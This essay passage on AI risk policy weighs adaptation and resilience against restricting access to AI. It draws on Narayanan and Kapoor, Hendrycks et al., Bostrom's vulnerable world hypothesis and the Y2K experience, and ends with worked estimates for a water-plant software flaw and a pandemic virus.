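Defenders can learn from early failures only if they survive them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, makes this point about AI accidents. Small accidents may show that companies are learning to use a new technology, but at some point the losses could become too much for a company or even a country to bear. Evidence that defenders can survive a failure would be a limit on the damage from any single event, together with a successful rehearsal of the recovery. For example, a bank can cap the size of transfers and show that it can restore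 its accounts from backups within a day. A town with one water plant and no spare pumps can't limit the damage from losing the plant or show that it could recover.

Someone must also have the money, staff and duty to act. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* attributes the US government's success in repairing date errors in its computers before 2000 to leadership, regular oversight by Congress, and measures to ensure that agencies had enough people and money. An analyst should therefore ask which office is responsible, what its budget is and how many people already work there, because a published strategy without these shows only what a government would like to do.

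Protection has to reach the weakest defenders, and averages can hide them. Suppose 95 of 100 hospitals repair a flaw within a week and five never do. The median repair time is under a week, but an attacker willing to target any hospital still has five to choose from. If the hospitals share a network, those five also endanger the rest. The time taken by the slowest tenth is a more useful measure than the median.

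Finally, the defence has to keep working after attackers adapt to it, or defenders need a replacement ready. Suppose a defence works for 12 months before attackers get round it, and a new one takes 18 months to build. If defenders start building only when the old one fails, they are exposed for 18 months out of every 30, or 60% of the time. If they start on the day they install the old one, they are exposed for 6 months out of every 18, or a third of the time. Evidence of how long a defence will last comes from tests that let attackers change their methods, and from records of how long similar defences lasted.

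An analyst who thinks each of the six conditions will probably hold can easily be too confident that all of them will. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only 53%. In practice the conditions are linked, because a government with money usually has better laboratories too. They can also partly make up for one another, so a slow response is tolerable if no single attack can do much damage.

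### Spreading defences or restricting access

Researchers disagree about how far AI policy should rely on this kind of adaptation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rely on it heavily. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Their measures include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on all of these. They also favour open releases of AI models, but more cautiously, because such releases might make a future superintelligent AI harder to control.

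They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which try to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, because many organisations already know how to train capable models and the cost keeps falling. A restriction also fails as soon as somebody steals the model. Restriction can also leave society dependent on a few companies, and if thousands of applications use the same model, one flaw exposes them all.

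*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends using the offense-defense balance to decide, case by case, whether to let a technology spread widely because it favours defenders or restrict it because it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The paper recommends restricting AI that can help design pathogens or attack critical infrastructure, and proposes tracking advanced AI chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into the models.

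Their best argument is that some defenders can't respond quickly, no matter how good their tools are. A power company often can't stop its equipment to install a patch, and the firm that wrote the software may have gone out of business. Replacing a burned-out transformer can take years. A pathogen multiplies while scientists look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The three accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is much easier to defend.

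Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply, in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that restriction gains a few months at most. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support this, since they found the best downloadable models only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to license AI models and restrict open releases, and might have to do the same for every powerful technology that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that programs called fuzzers have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly a defensive tool.

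Fuzzers helped defenders who could fix the bugs that fuzzers found, so the example is weak evidence about a power company that can't install patches. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended and face real risk. They also admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work well together, which the US government has not been good at. This is the weakest part of their case, because it means there may be nobody with both the money and the duty to act.

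Comparing how long defenders need to adapt with how long restriction delays attackers resolves part of the dispute. If a power company needs five years to replace its old equipment and restriction delays attackers by six months, restriction alone only shortens the company's exposure from five years to four and a half. Most of the benefit has to come from replacing the equipment faster. Restriction helps far more when defenders can finish their repairs during the delay, as in Toner's adaptation buffer.

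The two sides are closer on biology than their general positions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the same screening as a model for safeguards in AI systems. The two sides still disagree about how much to restrict AI companies over harm that has not yet happened.

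### When the first failure is too large

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes threats that would defeat any plan to learn from experience. He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

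The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in major ways. Devastation means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis assumes a world like today's, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret and no institution can make states cooperate. It also assumes that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they had to sacrifice a lot to do it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which is over 8,000 people worldwide.

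Two of his examples show why the size of the first failure matters. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, some cities might be destroyed, but most would probably survive, and governments could respond. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson.

Waiting for a clear warning may not work either. Bostrom writes that a warning could come only hours or days before protection must be ready. It could even come after that point, for instance if people deny the danger or nobody can explain it without spreading dangerous knowledge. But the protection he considers would take many years to build. In one version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers monitor the feeds for signs of an attack. At $140 per person a year, this would cost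 less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots stay in power, and he does not say whether it would be worthwhile overall. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Narayanan and Kapoor object to AI risk estimates because nobody has a sound way to calculate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The same objection applies here. Bostrom's best answer is that if the hypothesis is true, a government that waits for proof will act too late.

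For a threat model, the idea is more useful for assessing one technology than for forecasting how all of them will turn out. A society's success in adapting to car thieves or hackers is no reason for confidence about a technology that could do irrecoverable damage in a single use. Bostrom suggests responses other than mass surveillance, including background checks in certain laboratories, letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA, and speeding up protective technologies compared with dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

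### Building the capacity to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as something a society can get better at. They describe a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep going through this cycle. The cycle can be slow even when the danger is well known. They note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood its effects.

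To adapt, governments, companies and the public need a shared understanding of the problem, institutions need enough staff and money, and countries often have to coordinate. Bernardi's team warns that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could become permanent in the meantime. They therefore recommend releasing powerful models in stages. Their framework doesn't measure a country's capacity to adapt, but an analyst could estimate it by recording how long it took to get from a first report to a working defence for several recent risks.

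Paying for this capacity is easier if the payer also benefits. Jackson argues that countries and companies that handle AI accidents well could overtake rivals that adopted AI earlier. Suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion a year, but accidents cost each $102 billion, so both lose $2 billion a year. If one cuts its accident costs by 5%, it instead comes out about $3 billion ahead each year. This gives a country a reason to protect itself, but a company may still spend too little on preventing accidents that mostly harm other people.

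A serious objection to relying on adaptation is that poorer countries may lack the capacity to adapt. If a developer releases a model after checking that American hospitals can cope, attackers can also use it against a clinic with no security staff in a poorer country. The clinic's government may have few specialists to send and little influence over the developer. Better defences in rich countries can also make the clinic a more attractive target, just as metal detectors at airports pushed attackers towards other kinds of hostage-taking.

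The best reply to this objection is that defenders who start late can copy those who started early. Repairing computers for the year 2000 is a good example. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999, nearly all of more than 170 countries had started a serious national programme. They could use the tools and experience of the countries that started earlier.

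Copying works best for defences that consist of software or instructions. A country can't copy skilled workers such as nurses or electrical engineers, and West Africa needed help from abroad during the Ebola epidemic. A global risk estimate should therefore give a separate figure for countries with little capacity, and a developer who relies on adaptation should use that figure for those countries.

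### How the assumption can defeat itself

If people expect defenders to adapt, they may stop paying for the adaptation. Suppose a region's hospitals have a 20% chance each year of a large ransomware attack. An attack would cost $100 million if nobody is ready to restore their computers, and $20 million if a trained team is. The team costs $5 million a year and reduces the expected annual loss from $20 million to $4 million. Including the team's cost, the total expected cost falls from $20 million to $9 million a year.

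Suppose an analyst assumes that the hospitals will recover quickly and reports a risk of $4 million a year. The finance minister sees that the team costs more than that and abolishes it. The expected loss is then $20 million, five times the reported figure.

Successful preparation can have a similar effect, because it looks unnecessary afterwards. The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Organisations around the world spent years finding and repairing these programs.

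The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) quotes an estimate of about $100 billion for the cost of Y2K in the United States. Other US estimates went as high as $225 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion. The expected federal share rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999).

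Little went wrong on the day. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and an outage hit Hong Kong's futures exchange. The senators concluded that the work had been necessary, but the Australian economist John Quiggin judged in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. He thought governments had been too quick to reject "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to break and then repairing it.

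Quiggin's main evidence in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005) is that countries that did almost nothing had no more trouble than those that spent heavily, such as Australia, which spent $12 billion. The senators were also surprised by how well other countries did, but they offered several explanations. Late starters made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools that others had developed. Some set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready on the night.

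These explanations weaken Quiggin's comparison, but some also support fix on failure. If a country could get through the night with a late repair and extra staff, years of earlier work may have gained it little. The comparison is also hard to make because organisations had no incentive to report failures. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no failures, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

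The senators' own account provides the strongest evidence that people overestimated the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001% would. Out of a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Heavy spending was reasonable given the first estimate, but earlier tests might have saved a lot of money.

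Neither side can prove whether the Y2K repairs were worth the money. A House subcommittee decided that the federal money had not been wasted, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that it relied on how much companies had spent instead of investigating. Companies had heard the same warnings, so their spending is not independent evidence. Writing 25 years later, Quiggin says in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no serious peer-reviewed research weighed the costs and benefits. He also mentions an American report that called the repairs a success but concluded that fixing systems only after they failed had been the right approach for small businesses.

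That division is sensible, because a shop can survive a day with a broken till, while a bank that loses its records could harm millions of customers. More of the money probably should have gone to systems whose failure would have been hard to reverse. Organisations could also have kept copies of their unrepaired programs, run them with the clocks set forward, and published the number of failures to show how much harm the repairs prevented.

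Y2K also shows that governments don't always underprepare. Quiggin described a bias towards policies that protect officials from blame, in an analysis quoted in The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. That bias may have been unusually strong because the deadline was fixed and well known. The fixed date also made adaptation easier than it is against attackers, who can choose when to strike and change their methods.

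### Three estimates instead of one

To avoid both kinds of mistake, an analyst can estimate the risk three times: with no response, with the response that somebody has already funded, and with the response that people hope for. The difference between the first two estimates shows how much existing defences reduce the risk, which makes it harder to mistake a low risk for a reason to abolish them. The third estimate shows what more money could achieve. Until someone provides that money, decisions about releasing a technology or relaxing a precaution should use the second estimate and assume a response time at the slow end of the plausible range.

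Suppose 200 water plants use control software with a newly published flaw. Each week, attackers disrupt 1% of the plants that are still unprotected and have not yet been hit. A regulator has the money and staff to protect the 120 largest plants, which will take 4 to 12 weeks. The government hopes to protect the 80 small plants within 12 to 26 weeks, but parliament has not approved the money.

Suppose a new pandemic virus appears in a country of 10 million people. When doctors first recognise it, there are 10 new infections a day, and the number doubles every week. Each patient infects two others at first, and 0.5% of infected people die. The health ministry has funded isolation and contact tracing, but it has to hire most of the tracers after the outbreak begins, so the response will take 8 to 12 weeks to work. The ministry hopes for a permanent team, which would cut this to 4 to 8 weeks.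 Once the response works, new infections halve every two weeks.

| Estimate | Water plants disrupted in a year | Deaths from the virus |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 81 | 40,000 |
| Response already funded | 37 to 46 | 390 to 6,200 |
| Response hoped for | 14 to 32 | 24 to 390 |

The range of response times matters much more for the virus. At the water plants, a fast and a slow funded response differ by only nine plants, because the number of attacks isn't growing. Most of the remaining damage is at the small plants, so the government should fund their protection quickly. For the virus, a delay of four weeks multiplies deaths by 16. Readers couldn't see this from a single figure in the middle of the range, or from a plan that promised a response "within three months".

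The analyst also has to name the people who must act. For the water plants, the software company writes the patch, each plant manager chooses a time to install it, and the regulator checks that it has been installed. If the company no longer exists, the managers have to disconnect the equipment from the internet, and someone must have the authority to order them to do so. For the virus, the finance ministry releases the money, the health ministry orders isolation, and local health officers hire and manage the tracers.

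The last step is to decide in advance which signs would mean dropping the assumption that the response will work. For the water plants, one sign would be an attack on a plant that had already installed the patch, because it would suggest that attackers had found a way around it. Another would be that the regulator had protected fewer than 60 of the large plants by week 8. A third would be that attackers disrupted more than, say, 2% of unprotected plants in a week, since the estimates assume 1%.

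For the virus, the most important sign is the share of infections that come from people without symptoms. By Fraser and colleagues' formula, isolation that is 90% effective can stop this virus on its own only if that share is below 44%. The table assumes a faster decline, with each patient infecting only 0.5 others. Isolation alone would achieve that only if the share were 17% or less. If early studies find 30%, tracers have to make up the difference by reaching people before they fall ill. If they can't, the ministry should discard the funded estimate, plan for more deaths and consider closing schools or workplaces while it looks for a better defence.
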